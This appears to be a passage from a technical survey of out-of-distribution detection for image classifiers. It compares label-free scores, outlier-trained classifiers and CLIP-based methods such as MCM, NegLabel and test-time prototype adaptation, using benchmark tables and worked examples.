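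The next table gives AUROCs with ImageNet as the ID data. NINCO and SSB-Hard are near-OOD sets. The two detectors on the right use class labels, the first through a linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features.

| OOD data | Forte | DINOv2, maximum logit | Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.67% | 98.41% | 96.10% |
| Textures | 98.04% | 91.82% | 89.38% |
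| NINCO | 98.34% | 88.38% | 87.31% |
| SSB-Hard | 94.95% | 77.28% | 72.87% |

The gains on near OOD inputs are very large, but they don't all come from ignoring labels. Forte uses two more networks than the DINOv2 detector, and it can use the test batch. Testing Forte on one image at a time would measure how much the batch contributes. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Forte reached 97.6%, compared with 56.9% for Density of States Estimation. This comparison is also uneven, because the Glow model used by Density of States Estimation was trained only on CIFAR-10, while Forte's pretrained networks were trained on a far wider range of images.

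Combining networks helped in a test with cars and other passenger vehicles as the ID data and utility vehicles as near OOD inputs. CLIP alone had an AUROC of 88.8%, DINOv2 alone had 87.0%, and the two together had 91.4%. Adding ViT-MSN did not raise it further. The paper lists minivans among both the ID and the OOD classes, so a perfect score may have been impossible.

#### A pilot study of frozen networks

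Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler score in a pilot study for *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compared six pretrained networks of similar size, without fine-tuning, using ImageNet as the ID data. For DINOv2, its predecessor and a network trained to fill in masked parts of images, they used the nearest-neighbour distance. For three CLIP-type networks, they reported the best of four scores.

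DINOv2 performed best, with an average FPR95 of 29.27% on iNaturalist, two sets of scenes, and a set of textures, and 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets chosen to be difficult. The best CLIP-type network averaged 54.23% and 77.17% on the same two groups. Oddly, DINOv2 did better on the difficult sets. This may be partly because photographs of scenes often contain ImageNet objects; its highest rate, 42.78%, was on the Places scenes.

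The study also allows a comparison of scores computed from the same network. The figures are averages over the first four OOD sets.

| Score from DINOv2 | Needs class labels | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | No | 29.27% | 92.67% |
| MSP | Yes | 40.85% | 89.41% |
| Maximum logit | Yes | 41.73% | 89.06% |
| Energy score | Yes | 51.96% | 86.82% |

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the ImageNet labels raised its classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0% but hardly changed detection. The nearest-neighbour FPR95 improved from 35.3% to 28.0% on textures but worsened slightly on the other three sets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a loss of generality in the features.

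They repeated the pilot study with 1,000 random classes from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the ID data. Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 8.2% on 1,000 other random classes and 17.2% on classes closely related to the ID ones, compared with 9.9% and 29.9% for the best CLIP-based detector. DINOv2 had a clear advantage only on the closely related classes. It still represents some categories poorly, possibly because they were rare in its training data. The objection by Li and colleagues about missing features therefore applies to DINOv2 too, although to fewer inputs.

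### A binary classifier of ID images and outliers

If a developer has a collection of images that are not ID, the most direct approach is to train a binary classifier to separate them from the ID images. These auxiliary outliers stand in for the unknown OOD inputs. At test time, the score is the classifier's estimated probability that an input is ID.

Its optimal output follows from the training loss. Let p(x|i) and p(x|o) be the densities of the ID images and the outliers, and let p(i) and p(o) be their shares of the training data. If the classifier outputs q for input x, that input contributes

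−p(i) p(x|i) log q − p(o) p(x|o) log(1 − q)

to the expected cross-entropy loss. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q = p(i) p(x|i) / (p(i) p(x|i) + p(o) p(x|o))

Writing r for the density ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) and λ for p(o)/p(i), this becomes

q = r / (r + λ)

The output always rises with r, and no class appears in the formula. If ID images and outliers are equally common, λ is 1, and an input with a density ratio of 4 gets 4/5, or 0.8. With nine outliers for every ID image, the same input gets 4/13, or about 0.31. Changing λ doesn't change the order of the inputs, so it doesn't affect the optimal classifier's AUROC or FPR95. The same ratio appears in rules for deciding when a classifier should abstain.

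This formula also explains why likelihood is a poor score. Uniform random noise has a constant density, so if the outliers are pure noise, r is proportional to p(x|i). A perfect likelihood therefore ranks images as a perfect binary classifier of ID images against noise would. Such a classifier can learn to tell dogs from noise while learning almost nothing about dogs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. It separated noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged only 45.9% on seven other OOD sets, compared with 57.1% for the likelihood of PixelCNN++. Unlike the argument from typicality, this one suggests that a more accurate density would not solve the problem.

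#### Outlier exposure and an "unknown" class

Auxiliary outliers can also help train an ordinary classifier. Outlier exposure trains it to predict the usual labels for ID images and equal probabilities for all K classes on outliers. MSP then serves as the score. Another method adds an "unknown" class for the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the optimal scores for both. If m is the largest class probability for x, assuming that x is ID, these are

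- 1 minus the probability of "unknown": q
- the largest probability among the known classes: q·m
- MSP after outlier exposure: q(m − 1/K) + 1/K

The first is equivalent to the binary classifier. The other two also require a confident class prediction, which brings back the problem with ambiguous ID inputs. They also proved that the energy score, when trained with outliers, is equivalent to q at its optimum. The values below are invented and are for ten classes.

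| Input | q | m | "Unknown" class, first score | "Unknown" class, second score | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boxer | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Boxer or bullmastiff | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Aeroplane with boxer features | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Only the first score ranks the ambiguous dog above the aeroplane. Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme example, a classifier that predicts which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for that side is a probability of 1/K for each of the K countries. If the outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for them. MSP therefore cannot separate the common side of a coin from a poker chip, although a binary classifier could do so easily.

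In their experiments, however, class information often helped. They trained the same type of network in each way, with nearly nine million OpenImages pictures as outliers, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Detector | ID CIFAR-10, OOD CIFAR-100 | ID CIFAR-10, OOD house numbers | ID CIFAR-100, OOD CIFAR-10 | ID CIFAR-100, OOD house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 89.6% | 93.5% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
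| Binary classifier | 58.6% | 96.4% | 50.1% | 94.7% |
| "Unknown" class, first score | 79.6% | 99.5% | 60.5% | 97.4% |
| "Unknown" class, second score | 90.5% | 98.9% | 74.9% | 90.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.0% | 98.5% | 76.0% | 89.5% |

The binary classifier detected images of house numbers well but was close to chance on the near-OOD sets, where an ordinary classifier trained without outliers did much better. Training it jointly with a class predictor, with all layers but the last shared, raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 58.6% to 68.3%. It still did not output a class, but the class labels had improved its features. Joint training can also use unlabelled ID images, and it did better than outlier exposure when only a tenth of the ID images were labelled.

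#### The choice of outliers

These near-OOD results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a larger collection that its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. With outliers from that collection, the jointly trained binary classifier reached 94.8% on CIFAR-100, matching outlier exposure. The training differed slightly from the OpenImages runs, but the classifier probably did better because the ID images and outliers now came from the same source, so it had to rely on their content.

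A binary classifier can learn to tell OpenImages from CIFAR-10 partly by their source, which doesn't help it detect CIFAR-100 images as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a different method of resizing can let the classifier identify the outliers. The classifier then separates its training data perfectly but fails on new OOD sets.

Outliers that are too easy have a similar effect. When house numbers were the outliers for CIFAR-10, the jointly trained binary classifier detected other house numbers perfectly, but its AUROC was 55.2% on CIFAR-100 and 37.3% on photographs of classrooms. Outlier exposure with the same outliers reached 88.3% and 91.7%, because its score also uses the class probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend combining q with m for unknown conditions. The methods differed little on average, though, with FPR95s between about 18% and 20% over five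 combinations of ID data and outliers.

A developer without suitable outliers can try to generate them. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, used a variational autoencoder to do this in two ways. They altered ID images in directions in which the training data hardly vary, and they decoded vectors from the edge of the region that ID images occupy. The classifier was then trained to assign these outliers to an added "unknown" class. An ordinary classifier assigns a known class to every point, however far it lies from the ID data. Because the generated outliers surround the ID data, they should confine the known classes to a bounded region. With handwritten digits as the ID data, the AUROC on handwritten letters was 99.6%, compared with 93.2% for a Mahalanobis score. Covering the whole boundary is much harder for larger and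 more varied images. Detectors built on CLIP can use text in place of outlier images.

### Differences that do not matter for the task

Forte detects changes in appearance even when the classes stay the same. It separated ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes, from ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 93.6%. For blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, the AUROC was 82.3%. All these images show only covariate shift, so rejecting them is an error.

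The same sensitivity appears with synthetic images. Forte distinguished real photographs of golden retrievers from images generated from the breed's name with an AUROC of 98.3%. It also separated MRI scans from different studies almost perfectly. Ganguly and colleagues present both results as strengths, which they are if the aim is to detect fakes or differences between scanners. But a dog classifier should still label a convincing synthetic golden retriever as a golden retriever. Similarly, a hospital that installs a new scanner might find that the detector rejects every scan, including those the classifier would have classified correctly.

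A warning about an unfamiliar image can be useful even when its class is familiar, because a classifier is more likely to get a sketch wrong than a photograph. But a detector without labels can't distinguish changes that affect classification from changes that don't. If all the training dogs stood on grass, a dog on snow would be unusual, whether or not the classifier uses the background.

Labels also determine how different an input must be from the training data to count as new. The same photographs of dogs could help train a breed classifier or a classifier that separates dogs from cats. A breed missing from the photographs is OOD for the first classifier and ID for the second, but a detector fitted to the photographs without labels gives it the same score in both cases.

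## Comparing an image with in-distribution and negative text

A vision-language model such as CLIP lets a user define the ID classes by naming them, so a detector can be tailored to the task without labelled training images. The user can also supply negative text to represent things outside those classes. Using text does not by itself make the score independent of the predicted class. The detector still has to reduce many image-text similarities to one number, either by selecting the best-matching class or by pooling all the classes.

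### Maximum concept matching

The simplest detector of this kind needs only the ID names. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced it as maximum concept matching (MCM). If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and the prompt for class i, and τ is the temperature, the score is

MCM = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

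MCM is MSP with text similarities in place of ordinary logits, so it is also a class-selected score and has the same difficulty with ambiguous images. Suppose the ID classes are boxer and bullmastiff. A dog with a similarity of 0.30 to both names gets an MCM of 0.50 at any temperature. An aeroplane with similarities of 0.25 and 0.15 gets 0.525 at τ = 1 and about 1.00 at τ = 0.01. MCM ranks the aeroplane above the dog at both temperatures, although the dog matches both names better.

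With many classes, the temperature can decide the order. CLIP's similarities cover a narrow range, typically from about 0.1 for a mismatched image and text to 0.3 for a matching pair. At τ = 1, the default that Ming and colleagues chose, the softmax hardly bends over such a range, and for K classes the score is close to

log MCM ≈ maxᵢ sᵢ − s̄ − log K

where s̄ is the image's average similarity to all the ID names. MCM then measures how far the best name stands above the average name. Suppose we add 998 classes to the two breeds, and each has a similarity of 0.15 to both images. At τ = 1, the dog scores 0.00116 and the aeroplane 0.00111, which is the right order. At τ = 0.01, they score 0.50 and 0.96, which is the wrong one.

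A high temperature therefore helps keep an ID image from being mistaken for OOD when it is ambiguous between a few classes out of many. It helps less when most of the ID classes resemble each other, because the average then rises with the maximum. This may not matter if the OOD inputs are far from the ID classes. For example, with 37 breeds of cats and dogs as the ID data, MCM had an average FPR95 of only 1.7% across plants and animals (iNaturalist), two sets of scenes (SUN and Places) and textures.

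On the same four OOD sets with ImageNet as the ID data, MCM averaged an AUROC of 90.8% and an FPR95 of 42.7%. Using the largest similarity without softmax gave 83.6% and 69.1%. In the multi-label tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, softmax instead lowered the AUROC by almost 20 points. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learn. Ordinary training already makes the correct logit much larger than the others, and softmax exaggerates the gap. CLIP gives an OOD image similar scores for all the class names, so softmax helps by magnifying the small gap between an ID image's highest score and the rest. They prove that softmax cannot raise the false positive rate if the temperature is high enough and the similarities of OOD images are even enough. The approximation above suggests a simpler explanation, that softmax removes differences in how similar an image is to text in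 general.

Replacing the maximum with a sum does not by itself improve detection. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the energy score with MCM on CLIP's text similarities in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. The energy score, which sums over the classes, had an AUROC of 79.6%, while MCM had 90.8%. The energy score keeps the overall level of the similarities, which for CLIP seems to hurt detection more than it helps. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled CLIP image features, the ranking reversed, with 92.3% for the energy score and 82.0% for MSP.

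### Candidate labels for OOD images

MCM compares an image only with ID names, so even an image that matches none of them well has a best match. Other methods also compare the image with negative text. An early one, by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, requires the user to know the possible OOD classes in advance. It applies softmax to the image's similarities to the ID and OOD names together, then adds up the probabilities of the OOD names.

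ZOC, which Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find suitable names for each image. It works as follows:

1. A text decoder, trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, generates candidate labels for the image.
2. CLIP compares the image with the candidates and the ID names.
3. The more probability the candidates receive, the more likely the image is to be OOD.

ZOC's result depends on its decoder. If the decoder generates "boxer" or "dog" for a photograph of a boxer, these candidates compete with the correct ID name and make the photograph look OOD. Ming and colleagues point out that the generated labels are not guaranteed to lie outside the ID classes. They gave ZOC a stronger decoder and filtered its labels, but MCM still did better on every OOD set in their test with 20 ImageNet classes. With all 1,000 classes, Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.8% and an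 FPR95 of 85.2% for ZOC. They suggest that the decoder produces few useful candidates when the ID names already cover so much.

A developer can also write the negative labels once and use them for every image. *Building One-class Detector for Anything* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a dog detector with "husky", "papillon" and "Dobermann" as ID labels and "cat", "bird" and "person" as negative labels. The vocabulary is open, so labels can also be broad categories or whole sentences. Without negative labels, a softmax over breeds may classify a butterfly as a papillon with high confidence, because the butterfly resembles the dog's ears. If "butterfly" is one of the negative labels, it receives most of the probability instead.

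Ge and colleagues propose two scores. With the signs set so that ID images score higher, these are

- the largest probability of any ID label, after a softmax over both sets of labels
- the largest similarity to an ID label minus the largest similarity to a negative label

Both scores still select the best-matching ID class. They reportedly outperformed MCM and the summed probability of the negative labels, both on classes not named by any label and under changes in appearance.

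This is evidence against pooling, possibly because a sum can turn several weak matches into a fairly high score. For example, if a violin has the same similarity to all six labels of the dog detector, the three ID labels together receive half the probability, although each receives only 0.17. Taking the maximum avoids this problem but penalises a dog that matches two breeds equally well. The better choice depends on whether ambiguous ID images or unnamed OOD images cause more of the errors.

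A photograph with several objects can match both in-distribution and negative labels, for example when it shows a dog and a cat and only one of them is an in-distribution class. Ge and colleagues therefore divide such images with a segmentation model and score the parts.

### NegLabel

NegLabel, the method that Jiang and colleagues introduced, replaces the handwritten list with thousands of words from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It selects the words before it sees any test image:

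1. It collects the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates and encodes each one with CLIP's text encoder.
2. For each candidate, it computes the cosine similarity to every ID name and takes the negative as a distance.
3. It sorts these distances and keeps the one at the 5th percentile, which serves as the candidate's distance from the ID classes as a whole.
4. It selects the 10,000 candidates with the largest distances as negative labels.

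Selection takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and comparing an image with 10,000 labels adds about a millisecond.

For the score, let A be the sum of exp(sᵢ/τ) over the ID names and N the same sum over the negative labels. NegLabel uses

S = A / (A + N)

with τ = 0.01. This is the ID names' total share of a softmax over both sets of labels. It contains no maximum, so it is a pooled score. The table adds one negative label, "aircraft", to the earlier example with two breeds. The dog has a similarity of 0.20 to it and the aeroplane 0.28.

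| Score | Ambiguous dog | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| MCM, τ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Largest ID share with the negative label, τ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Summed ID share with the negative label, τ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The summed share separates the two images most clearly, but the largest share also ranks them correctly. The negative label has already corrected the order before any summing takes place. At the same temperature, the two shares differ by exactly the factor MCM:

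largest ID share = summed ID share × MCM

Two of the scores for a classifier with an "unknown" class were related in the same way, since the probability of being ID was q and the probability of the best class was q·m. Multiplying by MCM penalizes ambiguity again. If the aeroplane also had a similarity of 0.28 to "boxer", the largest share would be about 0.50 for both images, but the summed shares would be 1.00 and 0.50.

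#### Negative labels or summing

On ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, NegLabel had an average AUROC of 94.2% and an FPR95 of 25.4%, compared with 90.8% and 43.9% for MCM. On a harder test, with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data and ten others as the OOD data, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 40.2%, compared with 60.0% for MCM.

Jiang and colleagues also tried using the largest share with the same negative labels. In this test, which left out a later averaging step, summing the shares gave a slightly better AUROC (93.8% against 93.5%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (28.2% against 27.5%). Summing therefore made very little difference on this benchmark, and most of NegLabel's advantage over MCM came from the negative labels.

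Pooling may matter more when CLIP often gets the class wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the ordinary ID photographs with harder images of ImageNet classes:

| ID images | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 76.7% | 94.5% |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | 72.2% | 87.9% |

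The last row resembles the earlier comparisons of misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs, although a classifier other than CLIP made the mistakes. MCM lost almost 19 points of AUROC and NegLabel about 6. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to summing, which treats the ID classes as a whole and so tolerates confusion between them. This is plausible, but MCM also lacks NegLabel's negative labels. Testing NegLabel on the same images with the largest share instead of the sum would show how much of its robustness comes from summing.

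#### How distant the words should be

Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why having many negative labels helps. It assumes that each label matches an ID image with probability p₁ and an OOD image with a higher probability p₂. With M independent labels, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. If p₁ is 1%, p₂ is 2% and M is 100, the average counts are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.4, so the two distributions overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14, so the distributions barely overlap.

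Real labels are not independent, and the probabilities change as the list grows. The next table compares the most distant words with randomly chosen ones by average AUROC.

| Number of negative labels | Most distant words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| 50,000 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

The 100 most distant words are almost useless because they are far from practically every image, ID or OOD. A good negative label must be far from the ID names but close to something that might appear in a photo. The distance rule checks only the first condition, and the large number of labels makes up for this. Beyond 10,000 labels, the list starts to include words that match ID images, and the AUROC falls.

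The source of the negative labels matters too. With titles of English Wikipedia articles instead of WordNet words, the AUROC was 88.2%, lower than that of MCM, which uses no negative labels.

### Negative labels that overlap with ID classes

A word distant from the ID labels can still describe an ID image. *NegRefine* (2025) identifies two types of unsuitable labels that NegLabel selects, subcategories of ID classes and proper nouns. Subcategories are especially harmful because CLIP tends to give specific labels a higher similarity than general ones. If "dog" is an ID class and "whippet" is a negative label, a photograph of a whippet might have a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.30 to "whippet". If all other labels are negligible, its score is 0.05, the same as the aeroplane's in the example, so the detector rejects the image even though the classifier correctly labels it "dog".

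The percentile in step 3 may be partly why such words get through. With a thousand ID classes, using the 5th percentile leaves out roughly the 50 nearest names. A word can almost duplicate one ID name and still count as distant because it is far from the other 950. Jiang and colleagues chose the percentile to stop a few unusual ID names from distorting the distance. Using the nearest name instead would block near-duplicates, but it lowered the average AUROC from 94.2% to 94.0%.

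#### Averaging over groups

NegLabel limits how much one negative label can lower the score by splitting the negative labels into 100 groups. It computes S for each group and averages the results. In the whippet example, 99 groups give a score of about 1 and the group with "whippet" gives 0.05, so the average is 0.99. Grouping raised the AUROC from 93.8% to 94.2% and cut the FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

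The same averaging would hide an OOD image that matches only one negative label. If an aeroplane matched only "aircraft" on the negative list, the 99 groups without that label might accept it as a boxer. Grouping helped on all four OOD sets, so their images probably tend to match negative labels in many groups.

#### Debiased negative mining

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, treat the overlap as a statistical problem. They assume that a share π of the words in a corpus relate to some ID class and that the rest are true negatives. For any image, the average of exp(s/τ) over all the words is then a mixture of two averages, which we can solve for the one we want:

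average over true negatives = (average over all words − π × average over related words) / (1 − π)

The method does not require identifying which words are related. It estimates the first average from 12,000 words in dense regions of the text space, which are assumed to be representative of the corpus. It estimates the second from artificial related words, made by adding a little random noise to the vectors of the ID names. The corrected average then replaces the average from the mined labels in the summed share, with π set to 0.5.

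With the same encoder, this raised NegLabel's AUROC on ImageNet from 94.2% to 94.5% and lowered its FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4%. The FPR95 improved on every OOD set, and most on textures, where it fell from 43.6% to 38.7%.

The subtraction may not be what helps. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of 512 directions, so an artificial related word has a cosine similarity of more than 0.999 to the ID name it came from and does not resemble a subcategory such as "whippet". If we ignore the noise, the score depends on the image only through a/u, where a is the average of exp(s/τ) over the ID names and u is the same average over one group of corpus words. The score rises with a/u with or without the subtraction. For ImageNet's thousand classes and groups of 120 words, the subtraction would leave the order of the images by each group's score unchanged, so it could change the final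 order only through the averaging over groups.

Much of the gain therefore likely comes from the different choice of words. Peng and colleagues also found that results stayed stable over a wide range of π, which fits this explanation.

### Sensitivity to wording

A detector built on text also depends on how the developer phrases the prompts. Jiang and colleagues tested NegLabel with several templates, with these average results on ImageNet:

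| Prompt for "boxer" | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| A dark photo of a boxer. | 86.5% | 54.0% |
| A photo of a boxer. | 91.3% | 36.8% |
| Boxer. | 93.7% | 28.3% |
| The nice boxer. | 94.2% | 25.4% |

The template also applies to the negative labels, so it changes both which words NegLabel selects and how well they match the image. The second and last rows differ by almost 3 points of AUROC, nearly as much as NegLabel's whole advantage over MCM. The researchers suggest that neutral words such as "photo" make all the text vectors more alike. They compared the templates on the OOD sets used for the main results, so 94.2% may be somewhat optimistic for a new application.

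Averaging the text vectors of several prompts can reduce the dependence on any one phrase. Ming and colleagues averaged five prompts for each class, which lowered MCM's FPR95 on a larger version of CLIP from 38.2% to 35.2%. This added no computation per image because the averages can be prepared in advance.

*An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a broader analysis that perturbed the images and the prompts separately. Detection was robust to common types of image noise but highly sensitive to how the prompts were phrased. This is a problem for developers, who have to choose the wording, usually without OOD images to test it on.

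Lee and colleagues also describe three regularities that make detection with text possible:

- An ID image is on average more similar to the prompt for its true class than to the best of the other ID prompts.
- An ID image's largest similarity to an ID prompt is on average higher than an OOD image's.
- Subtracting the similarity to an OOD prompt separates the two groups better than the largest ID similarity alone.

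These statements are about averages, so they allow many individual exceptions. Textures, for example, lay close to the ImageNet photographs in a two-dimensional projection of CLIP's image vectors, and were hard for detectors to separate from those photographs.

The pipeline in this analysis uses general OOD prompts such as "an unrelated object" instead of mined words. Its score takes the maximum similarity between the image and any ID prompt, then normalises it over all the ID and OOD prompts. The two scores by Ge and colleagues also take a maximum. Lee and colleagues describe this approach as common, so scores that depend on the predicted class are still used with negative text. Other methods, such as CLIPN, learn their negative text through training.

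### The gap between image and text vectors

The modality gap is another source of error, and better wording may not remove it. CLIP places images and texts in one space, but several studies have found that image and text vectors occupy separate regions. The vector for "a photo of a boxer" can be the closest text vector to photographs of boxers and still poorly approximate their centre.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask which vector would represent each class best if labelled images were available. They call such a representative vector a prototype. Minimising the usual classification loss produces prototypes that are weighted combinations of image vectors. If r is a text vector of length one and c is the length of its projection onto the space that the image vectors span, then the squared distance between r and the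 best prototype w satisfies

‖r − w‖² ≥ 2(1 − c)

For example, if c is 0.6, the squared distance is at least 0.8, however the developer words the prompt that produced r.

If the image vectors span the whole space, c is 1 and the bound is zero. CLIP's ViT-B/16 vectors have 512 dimensions, and thousands of varied photographs may well span all of them. Text vectors could still be far from the best prototypes, but this inequality wouldn't prove it. Image-based prototypes also don't guarantee better detection. Ming and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to class means from CLIP's image features and got an AUROC of 73.1% on ImageNet, compared with 90.8% for MCM. That comparison changed both the distance measure and the prototypes, so it doesn't show whether image-based prototypes help or hurt detection.

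### Learning from the test images

A detector without labelled images can still collect image features as it runs. AdaNeg, introduced in 2024, stores features of test images and builds negative prototypes from them. This is meant to adapt the negatives to the OOD inputs that arrive, which may have little to do with the words from WordNet. The final score combines the prototype-based score with the NegLabel score.

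Hu and colleagues update the ID prototypes too. Their method starts with the text vectors of the ID names and negative labels, and then repeats these steps for each test image z:

1. It computes the ordinary NegLabel score from the original text vectors.
2. If the score is at least β, a threshold above 0.5, it updates the ID prototypes. If the score is at most 1 − β, it updates the negative ones. In between, it leaves them all unchanged.
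3. It scores the image with the NegLabel formula, but with the updated prototypes in place of the text vectors.

Within the chosen set, the update to the prototype of class y is proportional to (P_y − Q_y)z, where P_y is the probability of class y computed from CLIP's text vectors and Q_y is the probability computed from the current prototypes. P and Q use separate temperatures. If the temperatures were equal, P and Q would be the same at the start and no prototype would ever move. If P is sharper than Q, the best-matching prototype moves towards the image and most of the others move away.

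The predicted class therefore influences the detector again, this time through the prototype updates. If CLIP mistakes a boxer for a bullmastiff, the bullmastiff prototype moves towards boxers. This may not harm detection much, because the final score sums over all the ID classes and a boxer can match either prototype.

#### Wrong early decisions

Mistaking an OOD image for ID, or the reverse, is more serious. Suppose a wolf gets a NegLabel score above β because it resembles a husky. The update pulls the husky prototype towards wolves, and the next wolf gets a higher score. At τ = 0.01, small movements of a prototype can change scores a lot. In the earlier example, raising the aeroplane's similarity to "boxer" from 0.25 to 0.28 would raise its score from 0.05 to 0.50. An unusual boxer could also score below 1 − β and pull a negative prototype towards boxers.

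Two features of the method affect how far such errors spread. First, step 1 always uses the original text vectors, so a mistake cannot change which later images the method learns from. An error grows only if the original score keeps producing it, as it might with a long series of wolves. Second, each update shrinks with the square root of the number of images accepted on that side. The hundredth update is a tenth as large as the first, other things being equal, so the earliest mistakes have the most influence. Correct decisions can gradually outweigh them, but images scored in the meantime will already have distorted scores.

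Hu and colleagues prove that their online procedure approaches the performance of the best fixed prototypes. But they measure performance by how well the prototypes reproduce CLIP's predictions, not the true classes. If CLIP is consistently wrong about wolves, fitting its predictions more closely will not correct the error.

AdaNeg's stored images carry a similar risk, since an ID image that it stores as OOD could count against others like it.

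#### Results on ImageNet

The next table compares the methods on the usual four OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the ID data and CLIP's ViT-B/16 as the encoder. The AdaNeg figures are calculated from the margins that Hu and colleagues report.

| Detector | What represents OOD inputs | Learns from test images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | Labels generated for each image | No | 81.8% | 85.2% |
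| MCM | Nothing | No | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | Distant words | No | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| Debiased negative mining | Representative words, with a correction | No | 94.5% | 22.4% |
| AdaNeg | Words and stored test images | Yes | 96.7% | 18.9% |
| Online prototypes (Hu and colleagues) | Words, adjusted by test images | Yes | 97.8% | 12.8% |

Learning from test images brought larger gains than correcting the word list, but it also gave the detectors in the last two rows more information. Like Forte, they can exploit the many similar OOD images in a benchmark, which a deployed system may not receive. Their score for an image also depends on which images came before it, so a wrong rejection is harder to reproduce and explain.

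The gains do not show how much of the earlier error came from the modality gap, because the updates both bring in image vectors and adapt the detector to the OOD sets in the test. Learning prototypes from one collection of OOD images and testing them on another would help separate the two effects.

### OOD classes from the pretraining data

All these detectors benefit from CLIP's pretraining, which precedes the choice of ID classes. An input counts as OOD if it lies outside those classes, so it may well show an object that was in the pretraining data. Good results on such objects may be weak evidence of how well a detector handles objects absent from that data.

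Negative labels rely especially heavily on this knowledge, because CLIP has to connect the OOD image with a word. How well it does so depends on the image. In one ablation, Jiang and colleagues ignored the ID names at test time and counted the negative labels whose similarity to an image exceeded 0.25. The AUROC was 99.0% on iNaturalist but only 62.0% on the Places scenes, probably because WordNet contains many plant and animal names that also occur in captions, whereas a street or a room may match few words that are far from the ID names. ImageNet objects in some of the scenes may also contribute to the gap.

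For a type of device that appeared after CLIP's training, the negative list might contain no suitable word, and even if it did, CLIP might not match that word to images of the device. The detector could still reject such an image because the image matches the ID names poorly. But with a summed share, weak matches to a thousand ID names can add up, as they did for the violin.

The ImageNet benchmark cannot measure this risk because it doesn't separate OOD classes that appeared in CLIP's pretraining data from those that did not. One could test it directly by training two vision-language models and comparing how well each detects certain objects as OOD. Both models would be trained on the same data, except that every image and caption of those objects would be removed for one of them.

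## Learned prompts and learned negation

The wording of a prompt can change a text-based detector's FPR95 by more than 20 points. Prompt tuning learns part of the prompt from labelled images, and several detectors use it to learn negative text. A method's training does not show whether its score depends on the predicted class. Some methods train on artificial OOD examples but still take their score from the best-matching class, while others combine all the classes.

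### What prompt tuning learns

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, introduced Context Optimization (CoOp), on which most of the later methods build. CLIP's text encoder starts by converting each word of a prompt into a vector. CoOp keeps the vector for the class name and replaces the words around it with learned vectors:

v₁ v₂ … v_M "boxer"

By default, CoOp learns 16 of these vectors with 512 numbers each. All classes share them, so it learns only 8,192 numbers in total. Another version learns separate vectors for each class, which works better on some tasks with very similar classes.

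Training needs 1 to 16 labelled images per class. For an image with true class y, the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is CLIP's softmax probability for that class.

The gradient passes through the text encoder to the learned vectors, but neither of CLIP's encoders changes. With 16 images per class, CoOp was on average about 15 points more accurate than handwritten prompts across eleven datasets, and more than 45 points more accurate on satellite images. The learned vectors need not correspond to any words, so a developer can't easily tell what the prompt means.

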